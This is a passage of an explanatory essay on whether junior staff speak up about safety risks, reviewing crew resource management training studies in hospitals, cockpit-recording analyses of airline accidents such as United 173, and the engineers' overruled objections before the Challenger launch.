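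Reviewers have found no clear link between CRM training and fewer accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine and other fields, on the premise that the training's true impact "has yet to be determined". O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, looked at acute hospital care, where deaths are common enough to measure, and called for larger studies that follow staff for longer.

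### Surgical teams in veterans' hospitals

The largest test of CRM in hospitals took place at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US veterans nationwide. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge each other about safety risks and to hold a checklist-guided briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Coaches then called every quarter for a year.

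*Medical team training and coaching in the Veterans Health Administration* (Neily, Mills and Lee, 2010), an early report on the first 32 hospitals, found that staff thought teamwork and communication had improved. Staff who have just spent a day in teamwork training may well say this whether or not their behavior has changed.

In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet had the training, using a sample of 182,409 operations. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 percent in the trained hospitals and 7 percent in the others.

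The main objection is that the VHA did not randomize the hospitals. Regional directors ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, and ready hospitals may be about to improve anyway. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths than the untrained ones, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year without help, so some of the larger fall at the trained hospitals may be a return to normal.

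Neily and colleagues tried to address this by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity. Deaths fell about 50 percent more in the trained group, a statistically significant difference. Each extra quarter in the program was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. These results make a real benefit more likely, but matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a hospital's enthusiasm for change. The simple comparison is also uncertain, since a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as 18 versus 7 percent about one time in seven.

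Even if the program saved lives, it may not have done so by getting staff to speak up more. Teams told the researchers about briefings in which they discovered that a patient was on blood thinners, needed a heart check or required an implant that wasn't in the room. A nurse doesn't need much courage to mention a missing implant when the team is going through the equipment on a checklist. By the final interviews, 47 percent of the trained hospitals reported better communication among operating room staff, while 66 percent reported better efficiency.

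Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that surgical complications also fell. Their analysis covered 119,383 operations at 74 hospitals, according to Socha (2012) in *Medical Team Training and Surgical Morbidity*. But the data came from the same program and the same three years, so any bias in who trained first could affect both results. The complications study therefore supports the training less strongly than a separate trial elsewhere would.

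Results from other hospitals are less convincing. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which surgical deaths fell from 2.7 to 1 percent nine months after team training, then rose to 1.5 percent a year later. It also describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues that randomized whole groups instead of individuals. Deaths fell significantly in both the trained and untrained groups, with no significant difference between them. Without the untrained group for comparison, the training would have appeared to work. But the trial's margin of error was wide, ranging from a 62 percent reduction in the odds of death, relative to the untrained group, to a 72 percent increase.

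### Reviews of speaking-up programs

Early reviewers were fairly hopeful about training. In *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) found two studies in which training improved the behavior of interns and residents, and three in which more staff felt able to speak up afterwards.

Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, examined 34 studies and classed the programs as effective, ineffective or indeterminate. Most were indeterminate because some outcomes improved and others didn't. In South Korea, for example, medical students became more confident about raising colleagues' errors but not senior doctors' errors. The Boston workshop was one of the few programs classed as ineffective.

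The successes are harder to interpret than the failures. Jones and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the studies measured perceptions, or speaking up in simulations and classrooms, and that some took no measurements before the training. One program they classed as effective, by Sayre and colleagues, trained nurses using scenarios, reflection and peer support. The nurses' speaking-up scores rose, while a control group's didn't. But the scores came from a questionnaire in which the nurses reported whether they spoke up, and nurses who have just been taught that they should speak up have an obvious reason to give themselves higher scores.

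A simulation trial led by Weiss is better evidence that training can work. Anesthesia nurses and residents who took assertiveness training spoke up more than those who took a different team-training course. Both groups took a course, so the attention that comes with any course is unlikely to explain the difference.

Newer research hasn't fixed the measurement problem. *Development and Evaluation of a "Speak-Up" Program for Patient Safety* (2025) tested virtual reality training for nursing students with the same five-question scale that Sayre used. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions* (2025) reviewed programs to reduce unprofessional behavior among healthcare staff, which included a single 45-minute session and ten daily sessions. Because the programs differ so much in length, even a reliable average effect would be hard to apply to a particular course.

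Some researchers now doubt that teaching people what to say is the right approach. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) calls communication training alone insufficient and tests a simpler way for nursing staff to escalate a concern. It seemed to help, though the evidence is from a voluntary survey. *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (2026), based on interviews with 17 health professionals, describes the gains from past efforts as "ephemeral". Some residents in that study saw speaking up as a threat to their professional survival, and teaching them better wording would do little to change that.

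### Training the listener

A course for nurses does not change the doctor's beliefs, workload or temper. A doctor who is sure the dose is right may answer a second challenge the same way he answered the first. Under the two-challenge rule, he should acknowledge the concern, but he can do so without acting on it. In the Minnesota role-play, the anesthesiologist answers the surgeon twice and still does nothing about the blood pressure.

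In the earlier inequality, a script may lower C, the personal downside of speaking, because the nurse is following a procedure that her hospital endorses. It does little to raise e, the chance that speaking changes the outcome, unless the listener has learned to respond to it. If trained staff speak up more and see nothing change, they may lower their estimate of e and return to staying silent.

In executive walk-rounds, senior hospital managers visit wards to hear staff's concerns and are supposed to act on them. Jones and colleagues describe one program that resolved 96 percent of the issues staff raised. Over six years, the share of participants who said they were reporting more incidents rose from 30 to 90.5 percent. The program had no measurements from before it began, so its results can't show how much the managers' follow-through contributed to that rise. In other programs, executives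 responded poorly or broke their promises to act, and staff became less willing to take part in later efforts.

Leaders can also block a program altogether. In a study of staff forums at 25 sites, the forum failed at seven. At each of these, a key leader, usually a physician or practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff stopped trying to raise problems. Assertiveness training for those staff would probably have achieved little while the same leader ran the meetings.

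The VHA program came closest to training listeners, because surgeons learned alongside the nurses who might challenge them. In *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2011) report that support from a hospital's leaders best predicted whether its teams later held briefings and debriefings. But everyone trained at once, so the results don't distinguish the effect of better listening from the effects of more speaking up or the checklists.

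None of these trials trained senior staff alone and then measured whether they acted on a warning. In the experiments on seniors' behavior, actors followed a script, so those results can't show whether a course would make real surgeons more encouraging. Jones and colleagues add that acting on a concern can take courage too.

In an obstetric simulation, junior staff relied mainly on hints, and senior staff were highly receptive to them, particularly in front of awake patients. The senior staff saw blunt challenges as disruptive and as a threat to the patient's trust. The researchers proposed teaching senior doctors to recognize and respond to hints, rather than only teaching juniors to be more direct. But the senior staff knew they were being filmed in a simulation, and they may be less attentive on an ordinary shift.

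## Accident files and cockpit recordings

In the hospital simulations, the actor playing the senior doctor was told to ignore the first warnings. Airliners record what the crew say, so after a crash investigators can check how a real captain responded to a warning. The recording that most changed pilot training came from a plane that ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon.

### United Airlines 173

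On December 28, 1978, the crew of a DC-8 carrying 189 people lowered the landing gear on their way into Portland. They heard a thump, the plane swung to the right, and the lights confirming that the main gear had locked did not come on. Corrosion had let the right-hand gear fall freely, which disabled the switch for its light, according to the accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport crashes (*United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon*, 1979). The captain decided to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared passengers for a rough landing.

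The plane began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for roughly an hour. In the cockpit were the captain, the first officer (copilot) and a flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. Shortly before 5:50 p.m., the first officer asked how much fuel they had and learned it was 5,000 pounds. The captain then asked the flight engineer to work out the landing weight after "about another fifteen minutes", with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. The flight engineer answered that this was not enough, and that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here".

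The captain nevertheless had him tell the airline that they would land with about 4,000 pounds of fuel. Nobody on the recording pointed out that by their planned landing time of about 6:05, the plane would have burned some 3,500 of its 5,000 pounds and had about 1,500 left.

The first officer soon asked about fuel again, and the captain sent the flight engineer to check on preparations in the cabin. The flight engineer came back and said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". He meant 3,000 pounds, or less than 14 minutes of flying. The plane was about five nautical miles from the airport. The captain said "Okay" and started discussing what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown.

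The crew kept circling. When the first engine stopped, the captain asked why, and the first officer replied, "Fuel." By the time the captain requested clearance to land, the plane was about 19 nautical miles out. All four engines failed within seven minutes, and the plane crashed in a wooded suburb about six miles from the airport. Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

*McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), partly blames the flight engineer for not expressing enough concern. It also suggests that the two junior men may have relied on the captain because he had far more flying experience. The NTSB said the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to the low fuel state and the crew's advisories about it. It said a contributing factor was that the other two had either not grasped how critical the fuel was or failed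 to communicate their concern.

The recording doesn't show which of these it was. As the engines failed, the flight engineer said there had been "five thousand in there", so he seems to have been confused about the fuel himself. If he didn't realize how little time was left, he had no urgent concern to withhold.

His remarks about fuel were like those of the trainees in the simulations who read out a falling oxygen level but didn't tell the doctor to stop. Nobody on the plane converted the pounds of fuel into minutes of flight. A warning such as "We have 13 minutes until the engines stop" would have been much harder to answer with a remark about the landing gear.

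### How the crash led to CRM

The FAA credits this accident and the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines 401 with prompting airlines to adopt CRM. The Eastern crew were so absorbed in a faulty landing gear light that they didn't notice their plane descending into the Florida Everglades. In both accidents, the crew's preoccupation with a problem did more harm than the problem itself. NASA held a workshop on crew coordination in 1979, and United started the first CRM program in the United States in 1981. According to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), KLM was already offering training in Europe in the late 1970s, based on research by Elwin Edwards.

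Psych Safety, in a summary with the same title, writes that United borrowed its first course from corporate management training. The course included psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed it as "charm school". After another NASA workshop in 1986, the courses became more specific to aviation, though some pilots still complained of psycho-babble. The C in CRM changed from "cockpit" to "crew", and many programs brought in flight attendants and dispatchers.

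By 1999, Helmreich and colleagues were presenting CRM as a way of managing error. They argued that crews will make mistakes, and that CRM skills help them avoid errors, catch the ones they make and limit the consequences of those they don't catch. The researchers hoped that pilots would accept CRM more readily in this form. It could also make captains more open to being challenged, because a captain who expects to make errors has less reason to take a correction as an insult.

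The FAA included CRM in a voluntary training scheme in 1990 but did not require it for all airline pilots until March 1998, almost twenty years after the Portland crash. The quality of the courses was also uncertain. *Human Factors* (1997), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found that the FAA gave its inspectors no standard for judging CRM courses at airlines that used its traditional training rules. One inspector approved a program because the airline "had a good safety record" and would probably set up a good program. The uneven quality makes it even harder to find any effect of CRM on accident rates.

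### Errors that nobody challenged

The largest official study of unchallenged errors is the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The agency listed every crew error in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 for which it had already found the crew at least partly responsible. It counted 302 errors, with a median of seven per accident. It classed 232 as primary errors, such as stalling the plane or skipping a checklist, and 70 as failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's primary error. These 70 failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them.

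The NTSB had already named 53 of the 70 unchallenged errors as causes of the accidents and another 12 as contributing factors. In 19 accidents, nobody challenged the last causal error, so the crew may have missed their final chance to prevent the crash.

Crews let some types of error pass much more often than others:

| Type of primary error | Total | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
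| Situational awareness (e.g. descending too early) | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision (e.g. continuing a bad approach) | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedural (e.g. omitting a checklist) | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All other types | 43 | 9 | 21% |

The shares are approximate. Colleagues did not necessarily challenge the remaining errors, because the records sometimes gave too little evidence to tell. Still, the gap between 55 percent for tactical decisions and 15 percent for procedural errors is large. A first officer can easily point out a missed checklist item, but opposing a decision means arguing with the captain's judgment.

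Unchallenged errors contributed to 31 of the study's 37 accidents (84 percent), but that share doesn't apply to all accidents, because NTSB had selected ones in which it faulted the crew. NTSB carried out 75 major investigations of US airline accidents in those years, and the 31 make up 41 percent of them. GAO used a broader sample of 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines from 1983 to 1995, including some in which turbulence injured a passenger. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of these accidents, and in nearly a third of that group, or about 15 accidents, the pilots had not followed CRM principles. Those accidents make up about 9 percent of the whole sample, and they include failures by captains to assign tasks as well as failures by junior pilots to object.

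One of these was a crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. A sudden change of wind hit the plane on approach, and the captain, who was not flying, ordered the first officer "down, push it down". The first officer obeyed without question, and 37 people died. He may have known the order was wrong, or he may have trusted that the captain understood the situation better.

The NTSB had the same difficulty with its 70 failures. It could not tell whether a colleague had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. Many probably missed it. In *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (2002), by Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, a pilot who survived a crash says, "If I had been watching the instruments I could have prevented the accident." The paper also cites observations of over 2,000 ordinary airline flights, on which crews failed to detect 64 percent of unintentional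 errors. Many of those errors were presumably harmless, but a pilot who hasn't detected an error can't challenge it. According to Sumwalt and colleagues, many CRM courses taught pilots to challenge others but gave little or no guidance on how to monitor. US Airways changed the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring" to make the job clear.

### Who was flying, and with whom

In more than 80 percent of the 37 accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Pilots usually take turns, so captains fly only about half of ordinary flights. Captains may keep the hardest landings for themselves, which would explain some of the difference. The NTSB tried to allow for this kind of bias by looking at the 15 accidents it thought least affected. The captain was flying in 13 of them, but the NTSB still drew no conclusion.

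Having the captain fly while the first officer monitors could plausibly be riskier for two reasons. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying the plane. A captain who is monitoring can also correct the first officer's mistake by giving an order or taking the controls, whereas a first officer who is monitoring usually has to persuade the captain.

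The captain and first officer were also on their first flight together in seven (44 percent) of the 16 accidents for which NTSB had this information. NTSB estimated that this was true of between 3 and 11 percent of flights at four airlines it used for comparison. Sixteen accidents is a small sample, but the difference is large. It fits the idea that people find it easier to question someone whose reactions they can predict, though crews who know each other may also coordinate better.

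Captains sometimes deferred to their first officers. In 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway at Detroit, where another plane hit it. The first officer had falsely told the captain that he knew the airport, and had also made false claims about his military career. The NTSB described "a virtual reversal of roles" between the two pilots. The captain followed the first officer's directions and twice failed to challenge him when he gave the controller the wrong position. Training juniors to speak up to captains would not have addressed this captain's deference.

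### Why a failure to act is hard to challenge

Of the 28 tactical errors that went unchallenged, 20 were failures to act. A common one was failing to *go around*, which means abandoning a landing, climbing away and trying again. Captains failed to go around 16 times, in ten of the accidents.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about these findings, explains why such errors are hard for a first officer to challenge. If the captain forgets to switch on a piece of equipment before takeoff, the first officer can point to the switch, and nobody will argue. If the captain continues a bad approach, the first officer has to decide whether the captain's judgment is wrong and when to object. The captain may have several seconds or even minutes to act, with no obvious moment for the first officer to speak up. The first officer may keep waiting, hoping the captain is about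 to correct the problem.

Suppose a plane passes 1,000 feet flying too fast and descending at 750 feet a minute. It will reach the ground in 80 seconds. The first officer can reasonably expect the captain to slow down, and can reasonably expect the same ten seconds later. In the earlier inequality, p, the chance that something is really wrong, rises as the runway gets closer. But e, the chance that speaking changes the outcome, falls because less time remains to act, so a first officer who waits to be sure may speak too late.

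Similarly, the captain over Portland kept putting off the landing by a few minutes until the fuel ran out, without ever announcing a decision to use it all. Each delay seemed small compared with the risk of landing before the cabin was ready.

Airlines deal with part of this problem by setting checkpoints. At 500 feet, for example, the plane's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within fixed limits, or the crew should go around. A checkpoint gives the first officer a definite moment to speak and a rule to cite, so the objection doesn't depend on whose judgment is better. In two of the accidents, though, the captain passed more than one checkpoint outside the limits and continued.

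The NTSB also recommended that pilots practice monitoring and challenging in simulators. In its study, it had suggested that the flying pilot make a deliberate error so that the other pilot would always have something to catch. It wanted captains to practice receiving challenges as well as giving them, which few of the hospital courses have included.

### What crews said in 172 accidents

The NTSB looked for warnings that crews should have given, while *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examined the warnings they did give. The researchers collected transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries, and analyzed 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.

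Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a potential danger or expressed concern. Routine checklist talk did not count. They then scored how others responded within the next three turns:

| Response | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | −1 | A first officer said the plane looked high, and the captain said it was okay |
| Ignored | 0 | A flight engineer warned about airspeed while the captain was looking for a light on the ground |
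| Affirmed | 1 | A first officer doubted they could run up the engines much, and the captain agreed but said to do their best |
| Immediate action | 2 | A first officer said they couldn't reach any airport, and the captain told him to declare an emergency |

On Surinam Airways Flight 764, the first officer told the captain, "according to that runway you look like you're high." The captain replied, "Now it's okay."

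Someone spoke up about a hazard in 170 of the 172 accidents. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, so the crew probably had no concern to voice. On average, crews spoke up about safety in 14 percent of their speaking turns.

Noort and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume a lack of safety voice causes accidents. That is right, but the finding is less surprising than it sounds, because a crew will almost certainly say something when the engines fail. Noort and colleagues count such remarks as safety voice, including "We can't make anything", which the first officer of United 173 said when the engines were failing. They also count appeals to air traffic control. Neither shows whether a junior pilot challenged the captain while there was still time to prevent the accident. They contrast their result with the earlier review's estimate that people voice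 44 percent of their concerns, but a share of concerns isn't comparable with a share of flights on which someone said something.

The results on listening are mixed. The coders found only favorable responses in 82 accidents and repeated poor listening in 33. The average score was 0.89, close to "affirmed". These results don't support the idea that captains simply dismiss warnings.

Some warnings were heard but came too late. Just before a US Air Force plane crashed, the copilot remarked that there were a lot of birds, and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to avoid them. In other cases, the crew could do little. The first officer of SAS 751 spoke up repeatedly after ice damaged the engines, but the crew could not restart them.

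The scale also overstates how well captains listened. A warning could be scored as "affirmed" even if it changed nothing, as in the table's example of a captain who agreed with his first officer's doubt and carried on. A coder could reasonably have given the same score when the flight engineer of United 173 gave the fuel figure and the captain said "Okay". An average near 1 therefore shows that captains usually acknowledged concerns, not that they usually acted on them.

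Crews who got worse responses also voiced fewer hazards. Noort and colleagues take this to mean that poor listening discourages people from speaking again, which would fit the earlier inequality. But the link was weak, and listening accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in how much crews spoke up. The analysis also used averages for each flight, so it can't show that the poor listening came first.

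Poor listening doesn't have to involve contempt for juniors, either. In the airspeed example in the table, the flight engineer of Kalitta 808 gave two warnings while the rest of the crew searched for a strobe light near the runway. The captain's next question was "Where's the strobe?" He may hardly have registered the warnings. If so, teaching him to respect his colleagues would have helped less than assigning somebody else to look for the light.

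### Power distance

A popular explanation for some crashes is that copilots from deferential cultures don't dare to correct their captains. Researchers call the underlying trait *power distance*, or how far people in a group or country accept unequal authority as normal. Noort and colleagues tested the idea by giving each airline the power distance score of the country where it was registered. The scores, from an index by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, ranged from 11 to 104 in their sample.

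Power distance predicted which crew members spoke up, but not how much the crew spoke up overall. When the score was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior pilot's speaking turn contained safety voice were about a third lower, while the odds for a captain's turn were about 35 percent higher. Captains in countries with higher scores may point out more of the hazards themselves, which works poorly when the captain is the one making the mistake.

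The researchers found almost no relationship between a country's power distance and how well its captains listened, though they had expected captains in high power distance countries to listen worse as well. This is some evidence against the idea that juniors in these countries speak less because their own captains rebuff them. Juniors may instead expect a rebuff, or think that correcting the captain isn't their role.

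A country's score is weak evidence about any particular pilot, and airlines employ many foreigners. Countries with high scores may also differ in training, equipment or kinds of accident. The effect on juniors was only modestly significant (p = 0.034), so it would be wrong to explain a single crash by the nationality of its crew.

### Before and after CRM

In cockpit recordings, the share of speaking turns that raised a hazard fell over the decades. It was lower after 1981, when it should have been higher if CRM had taught juniors to speak up. This was a strong result, with the year of the accident accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

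Noort and colleagues suggest that crews who listen better don't need to repeat themselves, or that CRM prevented the accidents in which speaking up would have helped. Another possibility is that the transcripts got longer. Their length ranges from one turn to 641, and a short transcript of the last frantic minutes will contain a higher share of warnings than a long one. Ten warnings make up 20 percent of a 50-turn transcript but 5 percent of a 200-turn one. If investigators published longer transcripts in later decades, the share would fall even if crews spoke up just as often.

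The first explanation holds only if listening improved, and the evidence for that is hard to interpret because the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper reports F(1,133) = 1.685, p below 0.001 and an effect size of 0.191. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and the numbers in brackets depend on the number of groups and observations. An F of 1.685 with those numbers gives a p of about 0.20, which is not significant, whereas an effect size of 0.191 would require an F of about 31. The paper's finding that captains got a better hearing than juniors has the same problem.

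A misprint may explain the discrepancy. If the numbers in brackets should be 133 and about 950, the figures agree, and the sum of those two numbers is close to the 1,090 responses that the coders scored. But a test of that form would compare many groups at once, so a significant result would show that listening differed somewhere among them, not that it improved after 1981. The recordings are therefore weak evidence that CRM made captains better listeners, although it may have done so.

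The changes in both voice and listening appeared mainly at airlines from low power distance countries. Noort and colleagues infer that CRM, which American airlines shaped, works less well elsewhere. That is plausible, and Helmreich and colleagues had already noted that CRM does not generalize across cultures. But airlines adopted CRM at different times, and the researchers used 1981 as the start date for all of them. If an airline began training in 1995, fourteen years of its untrained crews would be counted as trained, which could hide a real effect.

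### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The NTSB found a failure to monitor or challenge in 84 percent of the accidents it reviewed, while Noort and colleagues found that someone spoke up in 99 percent of theirs. Both can be true because a flight counted toward the first figure if one error went unchallenged and toward the second if anyone mentioned a hazard once.

The same crews can look silent or outspoken, depending on whether one counts flights with at least one unchallenged error or flights with at least one challenged error. The 37 crews in the NTSB's totals made about six primary errors each, and 30 percent of those errors went unchallenged. If each of six errors independently had a 30 percent chance of going unchallenged, and a colleague challenged the rest, 88 percent of flights would have at least one unchallenged error (1 − 0.7⁶) and 99.9 percent would have at least one challenged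 error (1 − 0.3⁶).

United 173 was in both studies. The NTSB didn't name the flights in its list of errors, but one set of entries closely matches this crash and includes four failures to challenge. The first officer and the flight engineer each failed both to express timely concern about the fuel and to object when the captain continued to circle. Noort and colleagues used the same flight as their example of a warning that led to immediate action.

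NTSB also used a stricter standard for what counted as a challenge. In another accident it reviewed, a first officer told the captain during takeoff that the engine instruments looked wrong, and the captain continued. NTSB recorded errors by both the captain, for not stopping, and the first officer, for not suggesting that he stop. By the standard of the recordings study, the first officer had used safety voice because he noticed a problem and mentioned it. A captain who listened well would not have needed the suggestion to stop.

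### What accident records leave out

Noort and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings can't readily measure silence. Their coding may also be less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. They used only two of the 172 transcripts, containing 291 speaking turns in total, to check whether coders agreed on what counted as safety voice. Agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the coders could well have disagreed about a fair number of remarks.

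A more basic problem is that accident records leave out the warnings that worked, and airlines closely guard the recordings of normal flights and near misses that could show them. Suppose 1,000 crews face a serious hazard and someone speaks up on 990 of the flights. If the warning prevents an accident nine times out of ten, 99 of those flights still crash. If the 10 silent crews crash too, there are 109 accidents, and 91 percent of the recordings contain a warning. Someone with only those recordings might conclude that speaking up does little good, although it prevented 891 accidents.

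## The Challenger inquiry: engineers who objected and were overruled

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains testimony from both sides. Unlike a cockpit recording, this testimony shows what people were thinking when they spoke and why some of them stopped speaking.

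### The joint and its seals

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which workers at the launch site stacked from four large segments each. The *field joints* between the segments had to hold in hot gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and putty inside the joint shielded them from the heat.

When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the steel parts of the joint away from each other. The primary ring had to spring into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol estimated that if it failed, the backup would probably seal during the first 170 milliseconds but had only a slight chance after 330 milliseconds. A primary ring that was slow to seal could therefore leave the joint with no seal.

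Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using it as a seal to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push the ring into place, and that pressure may be why most warm-weather flights showed no damage.

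The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals failed in the joint between the two lowest segments of Challenger's right booster.

### Nine years of warnings

NASA's own engineers objected first. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos saying much the same, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

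On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, which meant that one failed seal could destroy the shuttle. Headquarters waived the requirement for a reliable backup, and flights continued. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent as a reason to keep flying.

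In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints, and Boisjoly found the grease behind them blackened "just like coal". Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Less than two weeks later, the briefing for NASA's top managers did not mention the cold.

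Worse damage followed in April, in one of the joints at the booster's nozzle. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights. The two levels of management above Marshall didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

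On July 31, 1985, six months before the accident, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same problem occurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. Few of the trainees in the hospital simulations were as explicit.

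Thiokol set up a team, but the company had just told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who sat in on the team's work, began a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that others were delaying the team "by every possible means". He had come to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

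That December Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster project, asking to close the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system. Nobody had solved the problem. McDonald forwarded the request to NASA. Russell told the Commission he had made it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's records listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch, but Mulloy later said the entry was an error.

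### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Ebeling learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight and called the engineers together. Boisjoly writes in *Telecon Meeting* that he acted because he remembered the blackened grease.

Thiokol first raised the problem with NASA on a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he urged his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to warn Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Reinartz had been on the same call but thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and he didn't tell Aldrich.

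The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers presented their charts, and Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. People on the line pressed Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was a move "away from goodness".

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over its objection. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying. According to a widely reported quotation, he also asked, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words, but thought only people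 in the room with him in Florida had heard them.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, which became half an hour. In Utah, Thiokol's senior vice president, Jerald Mason, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and stopped for the same reason. About ten engineers were present. Boisjoly remembered only himself and Thompson continuing to argue, and no engineer speaking in favor of launching.

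Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out reasons to launch. He said that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the backup was in position to seal.

Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly was listening and did, but neither he nor anyone else spoke. He later testified that managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer out, and that there was "no point" in doing more. In the inequality from the first section, e is the chance that speaking changes the outcome, and for Boisjoly it had just fallen close to zero. Hardy, in Alabama, noted only that there were no dissenting responses.

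McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break and after the call. He told them he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. But the other sites couldn't hear him. His only comment on the open line had been to ask Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the backup ring, and Hardy took it as support for launching.

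Very little of this reached the people with authority to stop the countdown:

| Official | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| Reinartz, Mulloy's boss at Marshall | The whole discussion; he chose not to pass it on |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | That Thiokol had a concern, and at 5 a.m. that it had been resolved |
| Aldrich, head of the shuttle program | Nothing about Thiokol's objection, though Mulloy and Reinartz phoned him at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that recovered the boosters |
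| Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |
| James Thomas, the launch director | Nothing about the objection |

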